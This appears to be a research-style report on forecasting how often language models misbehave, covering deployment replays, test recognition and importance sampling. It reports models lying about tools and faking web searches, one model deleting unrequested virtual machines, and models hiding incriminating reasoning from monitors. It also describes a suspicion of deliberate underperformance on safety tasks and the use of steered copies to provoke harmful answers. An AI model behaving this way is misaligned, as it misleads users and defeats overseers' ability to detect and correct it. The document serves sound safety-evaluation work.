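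In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) suggest why the rates vary so much. A faulty line deep inside a program runs only if a series of decisions goes a particular way, so its failure rate is the product of many probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. The failure rates should therefore form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, called a log-normal distribution.

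In seven IBM and Stratus products, the standard deviation (σ) of the natural logarithm of the failure rate was between about 2.6 and 3.5. At σ = 3, about two-thirds of faults have rates within a factor of 20 of the median, and 95% are within a factor of 400. Bishop and Bloomfield also checked their explanation on a 10,000-line European Space Agency program with 28 known faults, and the observed rates were close to their predictions. If the rates are assumed to be log-normally distributed, √(2π)σ replaces the e in the bound. This lowers the bound by a factor of 2.8 when σ = 3, but halving it still takes twice as much testing.

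Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured discovery curves directly. Fuzzing is a way of finding bugs by running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. In one experiment, they ran LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 25 programs with a known vulnerability, and repeated this 20 times. They then rescaled the recorded times to simulate more machines, for example by treating six hours on one machine as 45 minutes on eight.

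The number of extra vulnerabilities rose almost linearly as the number of machines grew exponentially. Böhme and Falk give the example that each new bug found within 24 hours might require twice as many machines as the last. Finding the same bugs again was much easier, since 512 machines would cut the time from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. This speedup follows from the rescaling, which assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead. In practice, both tasks would take somewhat more computing power.

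That experiment included only 25 known vulnerabilities, but the pattern also held for crashes and for the amount of code reached in a larger set of 263 programs. It was less reliable in a set of six programs tested with AFL. For three of them, even exponential growth in machines didn't produce a steady supply of new test inputs worth keeping. Progress was also measured by the share of a program's branches reached, and the curve for one program suddenly turned upwards. When Böhme and Falk extended that run to three months, they found two straight sections with different slopes, so a forecast based on the first would have been too low.

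To explain the usual pattern, Böhme and Falk simulated a program with 1,000 kinds of event whose rates were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, and got the same straight line. They note that the line doesn't appear if there is only one kind of event or if all kinds are equally likely.

The straight line also holds only if the tester keeps using the same method. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding a given bug isn't fixed. Better ways of altering inputs, and better feedback about which ones look promising, can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude.

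### Does this apply to language models?

The formulas would hold for any system with fixed failure rates, independent tests and a clear way to tell one kind of failure from another. Bishop and Bloomfield's explanation for the wide range of rates may also apply to language models. A chatbot might fail only in a certain language, on an unusual topic, late in a long conversation and with an unlucky sample. The failure rate would then be a product of several probabilities, which makes a wide range plausible. But a developer can't use the software data to work out how many kinds of failure a particular model has or how quickly new ones will turn up.

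Kinds of failure are much harder to count in a language model than in ordinary software. Software engineers can count the places in the code they had to change, although Cobb and Mills call even that measure imprecise. A language model has no faulty lines of code to count. Suppose a million tests produce 100 wrong drug doses, each for a different drug. If the tester counts these as one kind of failure, they add nothing to f₁, but if each drug counts as a separate kind, they add 100 and raise the estimated unseen mass by one in 10,000. The sensible choice depends on whether one fix would correct them all, which the developer may not know until after trying it.

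Fixes to a language model are also less contained, because retraining changes parameters that the model uses for many tasks. It can remove many kinds of failure at once or create new ones. Fixes can cause new failures in ordinary software too. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the IBM failures to earlier attempts to fix something else. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without a failure. A developer therefore can't simply count tests of earlier versions towards n.

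A fix may also work only on the examples that the developer has found. Suppose a model fails 100 times in 100,000 uses before any fixes, and testing has found the kinds of failure behind all but 2 of those. If the fixes remove 99% of the known failures, about 1 remains. If they remove only 90%, about 10 remain, five times as many as the undiscovered kinds cause. The developer would then gain more from improving the fixes than from finding every remaining kind of failure.

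Training can also make failures harder to see. A former ExxonMobil engineer wrote *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The article warns that training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive more skilfully. The judge would then find fewer failures, and the Good-Turing estimate would fall, even if the model was no safer. The article also contrasts the years or decades of failure records available to industrial engineers with the benchmarks AI companies rely on.

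A developer could build a comparable record by plotting a discovery curve for each audit. This would mean sorting every failure in a large audit by kind and counting how many kinds had appeared after 1,000 tests, 10,000 tests, 100,000 tests and so on. A single new finding, such as GPT-5.1's use of a browser as a calculator, can't show whether discoveries are slowing down. If each tenfold increase in tests revealed about the same number of new kinds, the next would probably reveal a similar number, barring the sort of sudden change that Böhme and Falk saw. The model, the mix of test cases and the definition of a kind would have to stay the same throughout, because changing any of them could also change the curve's shape.

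## What can replaying real conversations reveal before release?

A developer with a popular model can reuse people's past conversations with it as a large supply of realistic test cases. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays such conversations with an unreleased model. It is the largest published use of plain sampling to forecast how often a language model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

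The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps only the conversation up to and including each chosen message (the prefix). The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the developer's list, and the developer adds any important ones. For each kind on the list, the developer writes a prompt for a language model that acts as judge, then freezes the prompt. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast. After release, the developer runs the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

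Each replay covers only one reply, so it doesn't show how users would react to the new model over a longer conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns made no meaningful difference to the estimates.

Using one frozen judge throughout makes the comparison fair, but it can't show that the judge is right. If the judge misses half the failures of some kind, the forecast and the observed rate will still agree, but both will be half what they should be.

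### How accurate were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, traffic from outside developers' software, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

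They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception or evasion, such as claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length, judged the replies. Checking 200,000 replies for 20 categories takes 4 million verdicts if each category needs a separate one. At the $0.002 per verdict assumed earlier, judging a reply would then cost four times as much as generating it.

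The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its main forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The next table shows six of these main forecasts.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
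|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some categories are a hundred times as common as others whichever model is in use. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and observed rates, compared with 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast.

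Williams and colleagues had predicted that their forecasts would beat that simple assumption. The forecasts scored better for 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common categories. The replays correctly showed that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, but they also suggested that fabricated facts would halve, when they rose by a fifth. These two results almost cancel out in the average, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining shortfall.

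Williams and colleagues found that the replays predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the score stayed at zero while the real rate rose, fell and rose again.

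For the 14 smaller changes, the replays were right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, little better than chance. A developer can't tell before release which group a category will fall into, because the 1.5 threshold uses rates measured after release. But large changes matter most to a release decision, and for those the replays also predicted rates more accurately than the no-change assumption in 8 of 11 GPT-5.4 categories.

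### Why calculator hacking went wrong

OpenAI uses the term "calculator hacking" for the sham web searches described earlier, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replays suggested that these would become about six times rarer between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but they became three times as common. Chance can't explain the error, because the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged replies in 200,000 replays, while the real rate would have produced about 70.

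To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations from its own deployment. The model and the mix of users matched real use, so any remaining gap between the replays and deployment had to come mainly from the test environment. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies to these conversations with its replies to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period, which isolated the effect of changes in user traffic. The test environment contributed more to the largest errors than changes in traffic did, and it caused most of the error for calculator hacking. A perfect test environment would have reduced the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

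The team suspects the main problem was that it generated the replays with different software from the live service, and it has since fixed this. In the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports no calculator hacking in replays of the new model. That is reassuring only if the revised replays can now reproduce the behaviour when it exists. The median error from the environment was still a factor of 1.5. OpenAI had also changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. A developer that keeps improving its simulation may therefore struggle to build a track record that shows how far to trust it.

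Misbehaviour rates also depend on user traffic. They often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during this time. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

The replays were more useful for discovery. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period, and the audit would have caught it before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour.

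### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, which makes each test less informative. In the worst case, the model never fails on the share a of test cases it recognises, and fails at its usual rate on the rest. Then n tests provide as much evidence as n(1 − a) tests that the model doesn't recognise. If it recognises 99% of the cases, a million tests provide as much evidence as 10,000, and the expected cost of finding a one-in-a-million failure in chat rises from $12,500 to $1.25 million. If it recognises 5%, the cost rises to only about $13,200. The tester usually doesn't know how much the model's behaviour changes, and so can't compensate just by running more tests.

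Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether the model recognized that it was being tested. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

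| Source of GPT-5.2 transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
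| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A realistic test doesn't need to eliminate such cases, because if a model behaves unusually well in the 5% of real conversations that resemble tests, a good simulation should reproduce that behavior.

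The first column probably overstates the problem with traditional tests, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or may not act differently. The other columns may understate the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

This uncertainty makes good results harder to interpret. After OpenAI reported incidents with GPT-5.6, the independent evaluator METR (2026) wrote that much less misbehaviour in future models could make it more concerned, since the models might have learned to evade detection. It argued that finding out whether they had would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional testing before release doesn't provide. According to the AI publication Transformer, Marcus Williams, the first author of the deployment simulation paper, later said he was "very worried" that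 GPT-6 Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety-related tasks it didn't like.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their tools return. In the trial described earlier, where a second language model imitated the tools, a checker mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time. Among other aids, the simulator had a record of the original session, which lets it return the same answer if the new model runs the same command as the old one. The record helps less when the new model takes a different approach, which is also when its behaviour is most likely to be new.

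Later trials, which used GPT-5.6 Sol (the version of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI tested most closely) as the checker, did not repeat the near-perfect score. The simulated session won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The original trial used an older checker, GPT-5.4, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean the simulations became less realistic.

The agent forecasts have had at least one success. Replays suggested that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. In one incident, the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it ran the clean-up on three others.

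OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same comparison for the next model. Across 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer flags than Sol.

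Unspoken awareness could still have affected the result, and so could the monitor, which judged behaviour by reading the models' reasoning. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags may therefore have occurred because misbehaviour became harder to detect.

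Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, 54,218 tasks without such a flag rule out only rates above about one in 18,000, even if the monitor catches every case.

### Can outsiders run the same test?

Only the company that holds private conversations has access to them, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used the replays to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9%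 of the time.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study covering two more models, found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The replays also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use. But in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

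Outside testers also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the judge raised the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts for concealed uncertainty much worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models were in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way. This may be because ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that common failures such as overconfidence may largely determine both rankings. In that case, the agreement would provide little evidence about rare, serious failures.

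### How rare a failure can replays find?

Before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in its ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. To be 95% confident of catching them all, they needed each kind to appear about 20 times on average, which is a rate of one in 35,000 in a sample of 700,000.

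The audit found nothing new. But a behaviour just below the threshold could occur about 70,000 times a day at the 2.5 billion daily messages that ChatGPT received in mid-2025. The audit also used traffic collected after release. With 200,000 replays before release, the same rule would give a threshold of one in 10,000.

OpenAI puts the limit for measuring a known behaviour, which is easier than noticing a new one, at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replays would contain only one failure on average.

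OpenAI points out that coverage grows with computing power and doesn't require people to write more tests, but a million replays would still probably miss the once-in-10-million catastrophe that Williams and colleagues give as an example. Under their audit rule, detecting a new kind of failure that rare would take 200 million replays. That would cost $2.5 million at the earlier chat price, which covers only one verdict per reply.

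They propose replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble and then correcting the estimate for the skewed sample, a method the next section examines. They warn that even this would not be enough if a new model has abilities that old conversations never call on. Someone who knew that the previous model could work for only a few minutes would not have asked it to run a project for a week, so no sampling method could find such a request to replay. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built to work for very long periods, after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured.

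## How much can importance sampling save?

In plain sampling, nearly all the test cases are ones the model handles well. Importance sampling draws test cases from a proposal distribution in which failures are common, then corrects the estimate for over-representing them.

### The estimator

Let x stand for a whole use, meaning an input together with the model's answer. D(x) is its probability in deployment, q(x) is its probability under the proposal, and f(x) is 1 if the use is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is then p = Σ D(x) f(x). A tester who draws n cases from the proposal estimates it as:

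p̂ = (1/n) Σ [D(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · f(xᵢ)

The ratio D(x)/q(x) is the weight. A case that comes up 1,000 times as often in the test as in use has a weight of 1/1,000. The expected value of a single term is:

Σ q(x) · [D(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ D(x) f(x) = p

The estimator is unbiased because q(x) cancels. Its average over many repetitions equals the true rate for any proposal that gives some probability to every failure that can occur in use.

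The proposal does affect how much the estimate varies from one run to the next. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, give a general formula for the variance, which in this case becomes:

Var(p̂) = (1/n) · [Σ D(x)² f(x)/q(x) − p²]

The variance of the estimate is zero when q(x) = D(x) f(x)/p, which is the original distribution restricted to failures. Every test is then a failure with a weight of exactly p, so a single test gives the right answer. Nobody can build this ideal proposal without already knowing p and every failure. But it shows that a practical proposal should aim to produce failures in the same proportions as they occur in use, not just produce many of them.

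### A saving of 5,000 times, and how to lose it

Suppose one use in 10,000 falls in a risky region, such as questions about combining two particular drugs, and the model fails on 1% of those uses and never elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is then one in a million. A tester runs 20,000 tests, half drawn from the region and half from everything else. The 10,000 tests in the region produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million, with an error of about 10%.

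Plain sampling would need 100 million tests for the same precision. At the chat prices used earlier, importance sampling cuts the cost from $1.25 million to about $750, most of which pays people to review flags. The judge raises only about two false alarms, compared with 10,000 under plain sampling. Reviewing them still matters, because a single uncorrected false alarm from outside the region, with a weight of about 2, would add one in 10,000 to the estimate, a hundred times the true rate.

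If there is also a second region that the tester doesn't know about, which holds one use in 100,000 and where the model always fails, the true failure rate rises to 11 in a million. The 10,000 tests outside the first region have a 90% chance of missing the second one, so about nine runs in ten still give an estimate of one in a million, an eleventh of the true rate. Most of the remaining runs include one failure from the second region, which has a weight of 2, and give an estimate of about 101 in a million, roughly nine times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over all runs, but hardly any single run comes close to the true rate.

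When a run misses the second region, the usual error bars don't show it. The tester sees about 100 failures with equal weights and calculates an error of 10%. A more cautious tester would apply the rule of three to the 10,000 clean tests outside the first region, which rule out only failure rates above three in 10,000 there. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean tests, the same number as with plain sampling. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of tests needed to measure failures in regions the tester knows about, but not the number needed to rule out failures everywhere else.

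In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) produced a similar error by changing the definition of a failure after the tests had run. They used a tiny model that writes children's stories and a judge that scores each story for toxicity. Under the original definition, a proposal built with a method from Angell and colleagues gave an estimate of 4.5 in 100,000, close to the true rate of 4.4. Liu and colleagues then lowered the threshold so that milder stories also counted as failures, and reused the same samples. The true rate rose to 29 in 100,000, but the estimate rose only to 12, 58% too low. They also prove that an ideal proposal for the old definition would never produce the newly added failures. A developer who broadens the definition of harm may therefore have to build a new proposal.

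### A less safe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues developed that method for the harmful requests described in the first section. Sampling each of the 313 requests 10,000 times revealed many harmful answers that a single try missed, but it took 3.13 million answers per model. They wanted to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request from far fewer samples.

Their proposal is a copy of the model made to refuse less often by activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activity by an adjustable amount as it writes. For a fixed request, D(x) is the probability that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the steered copy does. Each is a product of token probabilities, so a tester with both models can calculate it exactly.

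Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they are less like those the original model would write, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues used two techniques to control this:

- **Mixing** draws each token from a blend of the two models' probabilities. If the original model makes up a share α of the blend, no single token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α.
- **Switching** lets the steered copy write only the beginning of the answer, and the original model finishes it. The later tokens have the same probability under both distributions, so they drop out of the weight.

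Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the 313 requests to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point, then applied the same settings to all of them. With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked on 20 leading questions each for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts.

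The comparison is least reliable for the rarest failures. At a rate of one in 10,000, a benchmark of 10,000 plain samples contains one failure on average. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise and exclude requests for which the benchmark found no failures.

In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues found much larger errors. They gave each method a total of 1,024 answers and averaged the estimates over five runs. The last column of the next table shows the standard error that one plain-sampling run of the same size would have.

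| Type of request | Rate from 10,000 plain samples | Error of the steered-copy estimate | Standard error of 1,024 plain samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 19% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 62% |

Here the method was no better than plain sampling. For disinformation, the proposal made failures slightly less common than in the original model, with only 2.3% of its answers harmful. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and 1,024 answers may be too few to choose a good proposal. These failures are also fairly common, which leaves fewer samples to save.

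Their test on children's stories had a different problem, which was that the estimates varied widely between runs. For one story opening, the model wrote a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 tries, and the steered copy did so 45% of the time. But the steered copy's estimates varied so much that, by the usual variance formula, it was about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling. A typical run of the steered copy was still more informative, because plain sampling with the same budget would have found nothing 84% of the time, while the steered copy gave an estimate of zero in only about a tenth of runs.

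### What rewording does to the estimate

When each estimate needs fewer answers, a tester can compare many versions of the same request. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, for 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, which gave 7,725 prompts. Plain sampling at 10,000 answers per prompt would have taken about 77 million answers, whereas 500 per prompt takes about 3.9 million.

Rewording a request sometimes changed the estimate enormously. For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in 200 billion, compared with about one in 670 for the rewording most likely to produce one. The first figure is too small to check by plain sampling. It could also be wrong, as in the missed-region example, if the steered copy never wrote the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 is most likely to give.

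Angell and colleagues checked the broader pattern with plain sampling, on a subset of 100 requests with 100 answers each. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 5% with the original wording to 31% with the worst rewording for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Learning where a model fails

Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to the inputs and left the model unchanged. They wrote nine templates for school maths problems, each with slots for names, objects and numbers, and generated about 100,000 problems from each. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, taking a majority vote over several answers to each problem.

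To build the proposal, they used the cross-entropy method, which learns from failures as it finds them:

1. Start by giving every value in every slot the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of problems, run the model and keep the ones it gets wrong.
3. For each slot, work out how often each value appears among the failures, using the weights to correct for any values that the current proposal over-samples.
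4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. If the batch contained no failures, leave it unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Blend the result with the original distribution, so that no weight can become very large, and use it to estimate the failure rate.

The name comes from the quantity that the method tries to minimise, a measure of how far the proposal is from the ideal one.

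Importance sampling works well when failures are concentrated. In one template, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water value in a sugar-to-water ratio was 1. The model often treated the 1 as a cup to convert into teaspoons. In another template, 82% of GPT-OSS's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The model repeatedly calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini answering a fruit-harvesting problem by a vote of 16 answers. Kim and colleagues' figures imply that almost all of the failures came from a single multiplication, 35 × 43. That pair of numbers appears in one problem in 540, and the model got about half of those wrong. Measuring the failure rate to within about 0.3% would take roughly 100 million plain tests, but took about 650,000 with the learned proposal.

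Most savings were much smaller. Across the 17 combinations of model and template that still had failures at the largest number of votes, the median saving was 4.6-fold and the second largest was 17-fold. For Gemini on a problem about popcorn, where failures were more spread out, importance sampling saved nothing.

These savings count each majority vote as one test, although a vote of 16 needs 16 answers. Kim and colleagues also simulated repeated tests by drawing from a stored set of answers, which let them check the estimates against a much larger sample.

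On the template where Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as GPT-OSS, Gemini's failure rate was between theirs, at 0.0328%. The paper's title refers to "five-nines" reliability, or one failure in 100,000, but the lowest failure rate the researchers measured was about one in 5,900. They had to drop nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because the model got none of the roughly 100,000 problems wrong, so the method had no failures to learn from.

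### What decides the saving?

The saving depends mainly on how closely the proposal overlaps with the failures that occur in use. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of tests needed is roughly exp(δ), where δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the one the tester uses. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the ideal proposal's probability to the actual proposal's, averaged over the failures that occur in use. For plain sampling, the ratio is always 1/p, so exp(δ) is 1/p, the usual number of tests per failure. For the drug example with only the first region, exp(δ) is 200.

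The formula is only approximate when some failures are much better covered than others. Adding the unknown region raises exp(δ) to about 79,000, compared with 91,000 for plain sampling, which suggests a small saving. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an exact condition for the estimate to converge: the number of tests must be large compared with this probability ratio for nearly every failure. In the unknown region, which contains ten of every 11 failures, the ratio is about 182,000. The proposal therefore needs twice as many tests as plain sampling, because only half of them could land in the unknown region.

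The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's suggestion of replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble. Suppose a classifier flags the riskiest 1% of past conversations, and the developer draws half of the replays from them. The number of replays this saves depends on what share of the failures are in that 1%.

| Share of failures in the risky 1% | Reduction in tests for the same precision |
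|---|---|
| 100% | 50 times |
| 99% | 25 times |
| 90% | 4.6 times |
| 50% | None |

If the classifier misses one failure in ten, most of the saving is lost, because each missed failure that turns up in the sample gets 99 times the weight of one it catches. For agents at $5 a run, a 25-fold saving would still cut the cost of measuring a one-in-100,000 failure rate with a 10% error from $50 million to $2 million.

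Failures in several unrelated places also make a good proposal harder to learn. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), a paper on engineering reliability, notes that estimates become less stable then. Kim and colleagues learned a separate distribution for each slot, so their proposal can represent one failing pair of numbers but not several. If a model failed on 35 × 43 and on 20 × 17, their proposal would also sample 35 × 17 and 20 × 43.

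**Output length** matters when the proposal changes the model's answers. An answer's weight is the product of one factor per token, and *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that the variance of this weight grows exponentially with length. Suppose each factor averages 1 and varies independently by about 10%. The average squared weight is a rough guide to how many times more samples the tester needs. It is 2.7 for a 100-token answer, about 21,000 for a 1,000-token answer, and more than 10⁴³ for 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

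Switching back to the original model after a few tokens avoids this growth, but it helps only if the beginning of the answer largely determines whether the model will fail. That is plausible for refusals, but less so for an agent that deletes the wrong files after hours of ordinary work. Angell and colleagues describe how their formula would extend to reasoning models and longer conversations, but tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason first. Changing the inputs, as Kim and colleagues did, also avoids the growth, because the model answers normally and the weight depends only on the input.

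The two approaches therefore require different access. A tester needs the probability of every token under both models to reweight answers, and the original model's weights to make a steered copy. Outside testers of commercial models usually have neither. Token probabilities can also make an estimate more precise after the tests have run. Re and colleagues used them to reduce the variance of an existing importance-sampling estimator by a median of 12%, which was equivalent to about 900,000 extra samples in their experiment.

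To reweight inputs, the tester needs to know how likely each one is in real use. This is easy for a maths template, and also for a developer sampling from a log of real conversations, because the developer sets the probability of drawing each one. It is much harder for prompts that a person or another model has written for the test, since nobody knows how often users would type those exact words.

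### The cost of finding the first failure

If failures occur at rate p, a method that starts with no information about where they are can only find the first one by chance, which takes 1/p tests on average. Plain sampling can measure p with a relative error of r in 1/(p r²) tests. The number of tests therefore can't fall by much more than a factor of 1/r², which is 100 for a 10% error and 10,000 for a 1% error.

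The precision a tester asks for can make a method look better or worse. Gemini's 156-fold saving was for an error of about 0.3%. For a 10% error, plain sampling would have needed only about 105,000 tests. Kim and colleagues' method used at least 5,000 just to learn the proposal, so it could have cut the number of tests by at most a factor of 21.

The classic cross-entropy method avoids the wait by learning from less severe events first and gradually raising the threshold. Kim and colleagues couldn't do this because each maths answer was either right or wrong. The next section covers methods based on intermediate steps. Wu and Hilton's estimators search directly for inputs that cause a failure, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that for the rarest outputs these searches often find no such input and return an estimate of zero.

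A steered copy avoids the wait if steering reliably produces the behaviour. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, object that Angell and colleagues still need examples of failures to build and tune the proposal. This is a small obstacle for harmful requests, because a copy that refuses less often will produce plenty of examples, but it could be a serious one for a failure that nobody knows how to provoke.

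Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to make a chosen event more likely. The training signal measures progress towards the event, so they don't need an example of it. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a version of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For particular tokens that appear at rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included.

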